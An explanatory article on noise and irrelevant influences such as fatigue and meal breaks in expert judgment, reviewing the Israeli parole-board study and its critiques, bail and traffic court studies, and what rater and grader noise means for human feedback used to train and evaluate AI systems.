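# Irrelevant influences on expert judgment, and what they mean for human oversight of AI

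## Noise, bias and irrelevant influences on judgment

Courts, hospitals, universities and insurers depend on expert judgment, meaning a trained person's assessment of a case that no formula can settle. People who see a judge or doctor expect the answer to depend on their case, and to be much the same whoever gives it and whatever the hour. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have measured how far practice falls short of this. Part of their work concerns irrelevant influences (many papers say "extraneous factors"), which change a judgment but have no bearing on the merits of the case, such as the case's place in the queue. In the best-known example, a study of Israeli parole boards linked rulings to the time since the last meal break.

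A judge's ruling in one case should not affect the ruling in the next, unrelated case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes two men who bring the same chest pain to the same cardiologist. One gets a referral for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The other arrives at the end of the day, when the doctor is running late, and goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain. In AI labelling, when a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers to the same question, the choice should not depend on which answer is on the left or how many pairs the rater has already compared.

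People now also use judgments of this kind to train, test or approve AI systems. Any human judgment used this way is an oversight signal. Examples include a judge's bail decisions when a developer trains a risk-scoring tool on them, a physician's grade of a chatbot's medical advice, and a human rater's preference between two AI responses, recorded as a preference label.

### The error equation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, supplied a vocabulary for sorting the errors in such judgments. Bias is an average error in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. The two combine in a simple way. Take the error in each judgment, meaning the judgment minus the correct answer, and write it as the average error plus whatever is left over. Square it and take the mean over all the judgments. The cross-term drops out, because the leftovers average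 zero, and what remains is:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. In his interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" but thought it extremely important, because it shows that noise and bias contribute to error in the same way.

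Noise itself divides further. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for radiation oncologists, give the next step: the square of the total noise among interchangeable professionals equals level noise² plus pattern noise², and occasion noise forms part of pattern noise. Separating out that part gives the full version:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

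In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain the parts of noise using two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. Judge A's average sentence is longer than Judge B's, and this difference is level noise. The two would also rank the ten offenders differently, because Judge A is generally tough but goes easy on certain offences, while Judge B is lenient except when the victim was especially vulnerable. If those tendencies persist from month to month, they are stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times. For example, Judge A might give a different sentence on a rested morning than when in a hurry.

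Some of the medical literature confuses pattern noise with occasion noise. Dlugos and colleagues equate pattern noise with a professional's inconsistency over time, which describes only occasion noise. A doctor who always favors one kind of patient is consistent over time but still adds to pattern noise.

Suppose that a group of doctors scores the severity of cases on a 100-point scale, with errors of these sizes:

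| Part of the error | Size in points | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (the doctors score too high on average) | 3 | 9 |
| Level noise | 4 | 16 |
| Stable pattern noise | 4 | 16 |
| Occasion noise | 2 | 4 |
| Mean squared error | | 45 |

If a hospital eliminated all occasion noise, such as the effects of mood and time of day, its squared error would fall from 45 to 41, or by about 9%. The typical error, which is the square root, would fall from 6.7 to 6.4 points. Getting all the doctors to the same average severity would reduce the squared error much more, to 29. This is because each component is squared, so one that is half the size of another contributes a quarter as much. If occasion noise were 6 points instead of 2, the total would be 77, and occasion noise would make up nearly half of it. The practical importance of fatigue, hunger and queue position therefore depends on how large occasion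 noise really is.

For many judgments nobody knows the correct answer, and a prison sentence may not have one. In such cases bias can't be measured, but noise can. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which many employees judge the same realistic case independently and the auditor looks at how much their answers vary. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was nearer 55%. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. These figures compare people with one another, so they don't separate the different kinds of noise.

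### How large occasion noise is

Isolating occasion noise requires a more awkward design, in which the same person judges the same case twice, preferably having forgotten it in between. These studies usually report test-retest reliability, which measures how closely a person's first and second judgments agree. Researchers mostly express it as a correlation, where 1 means that the two sets of scores line up exactly.

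Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases more than once, including only experiments that reasonably resembled the participants' everyday work. The studies came mainly from medicine, psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. Some repeated a few items within one session, while others repeated the whole task days or months later. Average reliability differed between these two designs and between fields. Ashton called knowledge of the reliability of judgment "quite meager". *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives Ashton's averages as .78 across professions and .73 in medicine, and uses them to correct for unreliable judges.

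If the slips on the two occasions are unrelated, .78 means that 78% of the variance in one person's scores comes from the cases as that person sees them, and 22% from the occasion. For a doctor whose scores spread over patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, that gives occasion noise of about 4.7 points, more than twice the figure in the table above. This is substantial, but its share of the total error depends on how large the bias and the differences between doctors are.

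The correlation between first and second judgments can miss irrelevant influences. If a doctor scores every patient five points lower at the second sitting, the correlation is still 1, so it does not reflect a mood that shifts all the scores in a session equally. When the repeats are in the same session, participants may remember their first answer and give it again, which would inflate the correlation. An experiment may also leave out the hunger and time pressure of a real working day, in which case it provides little evidence about their effects.

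In a newer study, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick, Pepe and colleagues, 2017), pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast specimens, one glass slide per case, and read them again at least nine months later. According to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 84% of the time for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread out of the milk ducts. For atypia, the borderline category of abnormal but benign cells, self-agreement was 53%. The slides had not changed, so the reversals are occasion noise. They were most common where the evidence was ambiguous, which is also where irrelevant influences have the most room to affect judgment.

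Surgeons also sometimes change their answers when they see the same case again. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that gave surgeons 19 hypothetical cases on two occasions. Only two cases had fewer than 10% of answers change. In eight cases between 20% and 29% changed, and in one case more than 40% did. Few studies can show this effect. Dlugos and colleagues found 14 studies of noise in medical decisions and classed three as showing occasion noise, but one of the three was about distractions in the operating theatre and did not repeat any cases.

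A large dataset does not necessarily fill the gap. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Differences in the experts' general severity (level noise) accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the papers for 18%. When the model also allowed for differences in how experts weighed a paper's attributes, the experts' share rose to 61%, while the combined share of papers and journals fell to 7%. These figures probably overstate the contrast. At least three quarters of the papers had a single rating, and the experts chose what to rate, so an expert who picks only outstanding papers can look lenient. The attributes came from tags attached by the same expert who rated the paper, so they are a poor independent measure of it. Even so, experts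 still accounted for more of the variance than papers did in several checks, including one restricted to papers with at least two ratings. The analysis could not estimate occasion noise, because it did not use repeat ratings of one paper by the same expert.

A test-retest study also doesn't show why a judgment changed. A pathologist who reverses a diagnosis may have been tired the first time, may have noticed a different part of the slide, or may find the case too close to call on any day. Occasion noise therefore sets a rough upper limit on the scatter that fatigue or hunger could produce, provided that fatigue and hunger varied between the two sittings. In their newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on criminal sentencing "modest but detectable". Modest effects from these influences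 are compatible with a good deal of occasion noise overall, most of it with no identified cause.

### When an irrelevant influence is noise and when it is bias

Fatigue causes noise if the cases people judge while tired are random, and bias if they are always the same kind of case. The difference comes from the schedule, since a tired person behaves the same way in both situations.

In a hypothetical four-hour clinic, a doctor scores patients accurately for the first three hours, but is tired in the last hour and scores every patient 4 points too low. If the receptionist books patients at random, each has a one-in-four chance of being seen in the last hour. The average error is then −1 point, so bias² is 1, and the scatter around that average gives noise² of 3 (16 × ¼ × ¾). The mean squared error is 4. Noise accounts for three-quarters of it, and the rest is bias, which arises because tiredness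 only lowers the scores.

Suppose instead that the receptionist always books follow-up patients in the last hour, and that they make up a quarter of the list. Their scores are always exactly 4 points too low, and everyone else's are right. The mean squared error across the clinic is again 4 (a quarter of 16), and the overall figures look the same as before, but all the error now falls on one group. Under random booking, a second reading on another day would often help a patient. It doesn't help follow-up patients if the second appointment is also in the last hour, and a test-retest study of them would show the doctor agreeing perfectly with herself. The error equation reveals this bias only if someone applies it to each kind of case separately.

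People also differ in how they respond to the same pressure. Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias becomes statistical bias when professionals share it, and adds to noise when it takes different forms in different people. If tiredness makes half the doctors more cautious and the other half more dismissive, the follow-up patients' assessments will vary depending on which doctor they get.

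### Decision threshold and discrimination

Many expert judgments are a yes or a no, and an irrelevant influence can change them in two ways. It can move the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a judge needs before saying yes, or it can weaken discrimination, the ability to tell cases that merit a yes from those that merit a no. Econlib, discussing *Noise*, gives the example of two lenders. One has a misplaced threshold and turns down too many applicants across the board. The other approves the right proportion but has trouble with discrimination, so some of the approvals go to the wrong people.

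The standard way to separate them is to count hits and false alarms. Say that a reviewer checks 200 AI responses, of which 100 are harmful, and does so early in the day:

| | Harmful responses (100) | Harmless responses (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the response | 84 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Reviewer passes the response | 16 misses | 84 correct passes |

By late afternoon the same reviewer catches only 69 of every 100 harmful responses. If false alarms have also dropped, from 16 to 7, the reviewer's threshold for flagging a response has risen, but their ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones is intact. If false alarms have instead risen to 31, that ability has declined. Signal detection theory measures this ability, called discrimination, with d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations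 on the normal curve. In the morning d′ is about 2. In the afternoon it is still about 2 if only the threshold has changed, and about 1 if discrimination has declined.

The total number of flags would mislead a manager here. The reviewer with failing discrimination flags 100 responses in the morning (84 + 16) and 100 in the afternoon (69 + 31), so nothing seems wrong. The reviewer who only became more reluctant to flag drops from 100 flags to 76 and seems to be the one with the problem. Telling the two apart requires the right-hand column of the table, and therefore the correct answer for each case. Radiologists eventually learn which patients had cancer, but courts mostly have only a record of how often the judge said yes, and a change in that rate could come from either failing discrimination or greater reluctance.

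Threshold and discrimination can also be hard to separate. If a reviewer's threshold varies from case to case, for example rising after a difficult case and falling after lunch, the pooled table will show poorer discrimination even if the reviewer perceives every case as clearly as ever.

### Where human judgment enters the training and auditing of AI

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of training from human feedback, which runs as a loop. The AI system produces responses, commonly in pairs, and human raters record which of each pair they prefer. Developers use these preference labels to train a reward model, which learns to give preferred responses higher scores. The AI system then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system towards responses that score well.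 The loop can then repeat with new pairs. Raters see only some of the responses, and the reward model's scores substitute for their judgment on the rest. The reward model cannot distinguish patterns in the labels that reflect quality from those that reflect irrelevant influences such as the time of day. The usual statistical model allows for random errors by raters, but it treats systematic errors as preferences.

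Human reviewers are involved at other points in an audit. They write the criteria for a system's answers and grade the answers against them. They also check whether an automated grader agrees with people, read conversations that a filter has flagged, and approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposes.

Physicians' grading of medical advice from chatbots can be noisy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 yes-or-no judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of such advice, in which 186 physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing information seems to account for some of this. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no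 uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty alone made no difference, with disagreement in 13.4% of cases.

Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual answer, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality between answers. Based on the pathology results, they suggest that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the remainder. They acknowledge that this is a guess, since no physician graded the same case twice.

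Using another AI model as the grader does not eliminate occasion noise either. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different verdicts. Sibony and Sunstein wrote in their summary that algorithms are free of noise because the same input should always give the same output, which is true of a fixed formula but not of a model used this way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare identical pairs of responses repeatedly. On average, the verdict flipped 13.3% of the time for one model and 13.9% for the other. The median task had a flip rate of only 4% or 6%, and about a third of the tasks or slightly fewer produced no flips. A handful of tasks accounted for most of the flips, and the worst, a reasoning question, had a flip rate of 56%.

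## Israeli parole boards and meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on two Israeli parole boards made on 50 days over ten months. The boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. On each board, a judge advised by a criminologist and a social worker decided 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. The judges had an average of 22.5 years of experience.

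The judges stopped for a snack in the late morning and again for lunch, so each day had three sessions. At the start of a session, they ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. By the end, the rate was close to zero, and after the break it returned to about 65%.

Most of the requests (78%) were for parole, and the rest were for changes in conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. The judges turned down 64% of all requests. Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as refusals because the prisoner's situation stayed the same. Postponements made up 48% of the refusals and usually led to another hearing about a month later.

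The researchers tentatively attributed the pattern to a form of decision fatigue, in which each ruling uses up some of a judge's mental resources and a depleted judge takes the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing did seem easier, since unfavourable rulings took 5.21 minutes on average and favourable ones 7.37, and the written decisions averaged 47 and 90 words respectively. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental resources or mood, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest, because the judges ate in every break. Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal, was less cautious in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he attributed the pattern to the judges being tired and hungry.

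### Whether the order of cases was random

The comparison between early and late cases is fair only if the two groups were equally strong on average. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody could have arranged the order to produce the pattern. The judge chose when to take a break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in, so could not time the break to suit the cases ahead. The seriousness of the case just decided did not predict a break either. With rare exceptions, a prisoner's place in the order depended on when their lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the hearings or tell when the judge had eaten, and they left by a different door. In a survey, neither lawyers nor board members knew that a case's place in the session made a difference.

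They also used logistic regression, a method that estimates how several variables together affect the odds of a favourable ruling. Their model gave each judge a separate baseline of leniency and controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting. Some versions added the share of requests the judge had already granted that day, in case judges were working to a quota. Prisoners heard early in a session still had better odds, but the size of the advantage varied. The odds for the first case after lunch were about 18 times those for cases beyond the third in the same session, while the odds for the first case of the day were only 2.3 times those for later cases in its session. Of the nine early places in the model (the first three in each session), six had a statistically significant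 advantage.

A regression can adjust only for recorded variables. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in a letter to the same journal that the order of cases was not random. They had interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five prison and court staff. According to these interviews, a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within a session. In the data that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard collected, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer.

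Together, the two habits would make the success rate jump after each break, when the board starts on a new prison and hears the prisoners with lawyers first. But even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, these figures would give a fall from 35% to 15%, much smaller than the fall from 65% to nearly zero, so something else would have to contribute. One possible factor is that lawyers with several clients chose the order themselves and may have put their strongest cases first. *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, by the legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), takes this explanation from the same letter.

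Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied that the decline remained after they added legal representation to the regression. They also said that few lawyers had enough clients on one day to matter, and that cases were not ordered by prison of origin. Chatziathanasiou finds this reply inconclusive. Danziger and colleagues did not report how much the decline shrank when they controlled for legal representation, and they had the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. Their original account, that the order of cases depended on when lawyers arrived, also does not explain the placement of prisoners without a lawyer.

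*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from 804 new parole rulings made in the same setting in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Officials told the team, which included two of the original authors, that the prison service had set the order of cases at random. The 2011 paper gave a different account. The order can't have been entirely random, because lawyers were 17 percentage points more common among the first three cases of a session than among later ones, a gap too large to be chance.

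The new data do, however, allow a rough estimate of how much lawyers matter. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole than otherwise similar prisoners without one. A 17-point difference in the share of prisoners with a lawyer would change the success rate by about 3 points (0.17 × 18), so lawyers alone explain little of the decline. Representation was the only one of the 12 characteristics the team checked that differed between early and late cases, but the order could still have depended on things missing from the data, such as pending charges or an expert's opinion of the prisoner's behaviour.

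### How selective dropout can produce a decline

A decline can appear even when the order is random and the judge never tires. The psychologist Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, demonstrated this with a computer simulation of a judge who makes no mistakes:

1. The program creates 10,000 cases in random order. Each has a 36% chance of deserving a favourable ruling, which matches the overall rate in the parole data.
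2. Every case gets a length in minutes. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real hearings, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.
3. The judge takes the cases in order and keeps track of the time. If the next case would push the session past 60 minutes, the judge takes a break and starts the next session with that case.
4. The program works out the share of favourable rulings at each place in the session.

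The share started at about 45% and fell towards zero. The reason is that a long case fits into the end of a session less often than a short one, and favourable cases tend to be long. This is selective dropout, in which the kind of case decides whether it appears late in a session. The size of the distortion depends on how much time is left:

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
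|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |

The last row can be derived from 100 cases that might come up with five minutes left. On average, 36 are favourable, and 12% of these (4.3 cases) fit in the time left. The other 64 are unfavourable, and 46% of these (29.4 cases) fit. The judge therefore hears 33.7 cases before the break, of which only 4.3, or 13%, are favourable. Of the remaining 66 cases, which have to wait, 48% are favourable. A case that has to wait opens the next session, so the favourable rate also jumps after the break.

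How steeply the favourable share falls depends on how much the lengths of favourable and unfavourable cases overlap. In the real hearings, the standard deviation of case length was about 5 minutes. Glöckner used 2 minutes to avoid generating cases of negative length, and also ran a version with skewed and more widely spread lengths, which led to similar conclusions. But the settings for that version imply a much weaker effect. With five minutes left, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit, so the favourable share would fall only to 28%. It would drop below about 25% only by chance, however little time remained.

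The simulation also depends on the judge knowing roughly how long the next case will take. According to the original study, the real judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner replied that a rough guess would be enough, and that judges could base one on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer.

Glöckner then simulated a judge with no foresight, who starts every case and takes a break once a case has run past the limit. The decline disappeared, because whether this judge reaches the tenth case depends on the length of the first nine, which is unrelated to the merits of the tenth.

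The decline reappeared when Glöckner copied a detail of the original graph. Few sessions were long enough to supply cases for the latest places, so Danziger and colleagues had plotted only the first 95% of the data from each session. When a judge stops after running over time, the last case is the one that ran over, so it is likely to be long and therefore favourable. Leaving out the last cases thus removes favourable rulings from the end of sessions. In a simulation that also made successive rulings slightly alike, this omission produced a decline of about 15 points. For the judge with foresight, it made an already steep decline steeper.

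The omission can't be the main reason for the real decline. In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) obtained the original data, analysed all 1,112 rulings and still found a fall from about 60% to about zero within each session.

Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. Time management doesn't explain why the real sessions opened at 65% when the simulated ones opened at 45%. The high rate at the start of the day is especially hard to explain this way, because a board is unlikely to postpone a case until the next morning.

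Meier and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in their newer data. If judges avoid starting long cases before a break, late cases should be shorter, but the team found no such trend. However, their estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with cases getting about 15 seconds shorter with each place in the session. Over ten places, that would exceed the average difference in length between cases with favourable and unfavourable rulings. The decline remained when the team removed the last cases of each session, which is weak evidence against Glöckner's explanation because removing late cases made the decline in his simulation steeper. The decline was smaller when they removed the first three cases, which would include any that the judge had held over. None of these tests rules out selective dropout. The best reason to doubt that it was large is that the judges apparently did not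 know what was coming next, and the evidence for that is the original paper's description of the procedure.

### Whether the effect is too large to be fatigue

Some critics think the size of the decline is itself a reason to reject the explanation. The odds of a favourable ruling are 1.86 to 1 at a success rate of 65% and about 0.053 to 1 at 5%, which gives an odds ratio of 35. Glöckner converted this into Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81, a standard approximation, gives a d of 1.96. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, and laboratory experiments on mental depletion had found small effects at best.

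The psychologist Daniel Lakens went further in a blog post that Chatziathanasiou quotes, arguing that hunger could not possibly have caused the effect. If hunger affected people's minds this much, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", or would long ago have organised itself around the problem. On this view, the effect would be obvious without a study, so a reader can reject the psychological explanation without knowing what caused the pattern.

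This is a good argument against hunger or fatigue as the only cause, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. The comparison with laboratory experiments is also less direct than it looks, because d usually measures the effect in a depletion experiment against the differences between people doing a task, while in the parole data it measures the effect against differences in the strength of cases, as far as the judges' rulings reveal them. If many prisoners are borderline candidates, a small rise in the judge's decision threshold can turn many approvals into refusals and produce a large d. Nearly half of the refusals were also postponements, and it is more plausible that a tired judge would put off a difficult case for a month than that a hungry one would deny almost everyone parole.

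Other details in the data fit the hunger explanation poorly. Hunger should grow with the time since the last meal, whether the judge has heard three long cases or eight short ones. When Danziger and colleagues put elapsed time and the number of cases into one regression, only the number of cases was significant. They warned that the two are hard to separate, because long sessions usually contain many cases (the correlation was 0.72). Daljord and colleagues also estimated the separate effect of elapsed time at practically zero.

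### What earlier rulings reveal about depletion

Daljord and colleagues tested another prediction of the depletion theory. If granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a judge who has granted more requests than another by the same point in a session should be more depleted, and therefore less likely to grant the next one.

They found the opposite. Each additional place in the session multiplied the odds of a favourable ruling by 0.66, while each request the judge had already granted in that session multiplied them by 1.43. A refusal therefore reduced the next prisoner's odds by about a third. After a favourable ruling, both factors applied and nearly cancelled out (0.66 × 1.43 = 0.94). In this model, almost all of the decline follows refusals, which are supposed to be the restful decisions.

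The original paper contained the same clue. Danziger and colleagues found that judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one. They took this as evidence against a daily quota but did not discuss what it implied for the depletion explanation.

Earlier rulings can predict later ones without affecting them. Suppose one judge's approval rate falls slowly during a session and another's falls fast. The first judge accumulates more approvals and also keeps approving more often. A model with the same rate of decline for both will wrongly show past approvals encouraging new ones. When Daljord and colleagues allowed each judge a separate rate of decline, the average link between past and present approvals shrank by about half. The link remained clearly positive for two of the eight judges. Only one judge's rulings fitted all the theory's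 predictions, and two judges showed no clear decline within sessions. Most of the individual results were inconclusive because there were so few rulings per judge.

Differences between batches of cases could have a similar effect. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said that a board hears one prison's cases in each session. If some prisons send stronger candidates than others, approvals will cluster in certain sessions. Daljord and colleagues could not rule out hidden differences of this kind. They assumed that the order of cases was random and took the timing of breaks as given, so their analysis does not address the objections about lawyers or time management. They found the same decline with and without controls for the prisoner's record, but those controls did not include legal representation.

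The analysis therefore counts against the specific theory that judges run out of the energy needed to change the status quo. A looser theory of fatigue could still be right, such as that tired judges rely more on first impressions. But as Daljord and colleagues point out, that could make them either harsher or more lenient, and a theory that allows both is hard to test.

### What remains of the finding

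Judges on these boards ruled less favourably later in a session in two sets of rulings, though the pattern is much weaker in the newer set. Meier and colleagues found a fall in favourable rulings from about 60% to about 30%, an odds ratio of 3.5 and a d of about 0.7. With controls for the prisoner's record and for lawyers, each place later in the session reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places. An effect of that size is not implausibly large, and it would still matter a great deal to a prisoner.

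Meier and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ partly because they kept the last cases of each session. Another reason could be how the studies treated postponements. Of the 2,360 cases the team first collected, the boards had postponed 779 for administrative reasons, and the team left these out of the main analysis. The 2011 study counted postponements as refusals. Because postponements became more common as a session went on, some of the original decline could reflect paperwork and scheduling rather than a change in how judges weighed a request.

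The newer study is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same setting and shares two authors with the first. The team cannot release the data because of a confidentiality agreement. It also needed the order of hearings to be close to random, because it wanted to use the luck of an early hearing to estimate whether early release reduces reoffending. Studies of bail hearings and other courts provide a more independent check.

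Nobody knows which prisoners should have received parole, so neither dataset can show whether the boards became stricter or became worse at distinguishing the prisoners who should have received it from those who shouldn't. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Every break combined food, rest and time away from the bench, and some of the decline probably comes from how the boards organised their cases.

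### The hungry judge as an argument for AI in courts

The story of the hungry judge spread much further than the criticism of it. By July 2026, the Scopus database listed 1,012 citations of the paper by Danziger and colleagues. Chatziathanasiou found the story throughout the literature on AI in law, in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces.

The parole study is usually cited in response to worries about biased software. Much of this debate concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses a defendant's risk for judges. Such a program can use facts that correlate with race even if race is not an input. The workings of COMPAS are a trade secret, and judges may trust it too much. Supporters of these tools reply that human judges are biased too. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, wrote that decisions are "far less favorable just before lunch". If judges keep people in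 prison because of hunger, almost any software looks like an improvement.

Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias may be a good reason to use decision aids, but argues that this study can't support that argument. The study makes ordinary courts look more arbitrary than the evidence warrants, which distorts the comparison between a tool's benefits and the new biases it may bring. Chatziathanasiou also warns that describing courts this way without reliable evidence damages public trust in them.

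The objection about the comparison is more important, and it would hold even if fatigue had caused the whole decline. A court could give tired judges shorter sessions or, as Meier and colleagues suggest, compulsory breaks. To justify software instead, its supporters would need to show that judges make fewer mistakes with it than without it, and the parole study makes no such comparison. Some tools would also reproduce the problem. For example, if prisoners without lawyers had usually gone last, a program trained on these boards' past rulings could learn to count the lack of a lawyer against a prisoner.

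## Bail hearings, traffic courts and fasting judges

The Israeli parole judges chose when to take their breaks, and researchers still disagree about how the boards ordered their cases. Both problems are smaller in a court that has fixed mealtimes and hears people roughly in order of arrest. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied such a court in a large, unnamed US city. They analysed 96,318 arraignments (first hearings after an arrest) that 41 judges held between 2010 and 2015.

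The judge at these hearings released the defendant unconditionally in 58% of cases and otherwise imposed a condition, usually money bail. Defendants who needed bail generally went to jail, because only about 7% of them could pay at the hearing. The law required a hearing within 24 hours of arrest, so the court heard cases roughly in the order they arrived. One judge normally sat for a whole shift, either from 9am to 5pm with lunch at 1pm, or from 5pm to 1am with dinner at about 9:15pm. Judges generally knew nothing about a case until it began, so they could not save a long or difficult one for after the meal.

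### Adjusting for the mix of cases

The share of defendants released fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9am and 11am, and by almost 10 points between 5pm and 6:30pm. But the share of felonies, the type of defence lawyer and the balance between the two courtrooms also varied over the day, which could explain part of the fall.

Shroff and Vamvourellis therefore estimated what the release rate would be if the same cases were all heard at 10am, all at 11am, and so on. They used one statistical model to predict the time of a hearing from the characteristics of the case, such as the charge, the defendant's record and the type of lawyer. They used a second to predict the chance of release from the time and the same characteristics. With the second model, they predicted each case's outcome at the times when it was not heard. They then corrected those predictions using the real outcomes,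 giving extra weight to cases heard at an unusual time for their type. Statisticians call this method "doubly robust" because, in a large sample, the result is right if either model is right. It cannot correct for anything missing from the data, such as a defendant's rudeness in court.

After this adjustment, the release rate fell by about 6 points both between 10am and 1pm and between 6pm and 9:15pm. It was flat after lunch and after dinner. Shroff and Vamvourellis conclude that changes in the cases explain most of the raw decline. The raw and adjusted figures cover different hours, however, because too few cases came up at the very start of a shift for a precise adjusted estimate.

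### The missing jump after lunch

If ruling on cases had depleted the judges and made them stricter, a meal and a 75-minute rest should have undone at least some of the effect. A full recovery would have raised the release rate by about 6 points after lunch. The rate rose by 0.5 points from the last half-hour before lunch to the first half-hour after it (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). This is evidence against a full recovery but is compatible with a small one. Comparisons of 15 and 45 minutes on each side of lunch gave changes of −0.9 and 1.4 points respectively, neither significant.

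This result is more trustworthy than the 6-point decline because it doesn't depend on the adjustment. Whether a case is heard at 12:50pm or 2:20pm depends mostly on transport, paperwork and the length of earlier hearings, and the two groups of cases had similar recorded characteristics. The dinner break is a weaker test because judges sometimes worked through it.

The release rate did not keep falling in the afternoon, which it should have done if depletion makes judges stricter and lunch is too short to restore them. Judges might instead become stricter during the first few hours of a shift and then level off. That would fit the data, but it looks more like settling into a routine than running out of energy.

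The theory also predicts that tired judges will go along with whatever the prosecutor requests. Shroff and Vamvourellis had the prosecutors' requests for 39,157 hearings, and judges agreed with them at a flat rate within every session, with no significant change after lunch. Judges granted 99% of requests for release and set bail in 57% of the hearings where prosecutors asked for it, though rarely at the amount requested.

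The flat agreement rate also casts some doubt on the 6-point decline. Judges almost never set bail unless a prosecutor had asked for it, so if the requests had stayed the same, a 6-point drop in releases would have raised agreement by about 6 points. Prosecutors therefore probably asked for bail more often as the session went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been responding to case details missing from the data. If they were responding to such details, part of the remaining decline would not come from an irrelevant influence.

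### Traffic courts in Arkansas and bail hearings in New Jersey

Two smaller studies found more signs of fatigue. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, collected traffic cases that ended in 2019 or 2020 in Pulaski County, Arkansas. About 16,500 charges reached a hearing, usually an arraignment. In a session the researchers watched, the median arraignment took about a minute.

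Hemrajani and Hobert found that at arraignments, the chance that a judge would dismiss a charge fell by about 3 percentage points for each hour of the session, from around 30% at the start to under 18% at the end. One sentence in the paper's conclusion has the direction reversed, evidently by mistake. Fines did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected tired judges to default to the maximum.

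They found no effect at trials, which last an hour or two. They had predicted this difference, reasoning that judges take more care when they have more time and the stakes are higher. But trials covered only 1,793 charges, about an eighth as many as arraignments, so the study could have missed an effect of the same size at trials.

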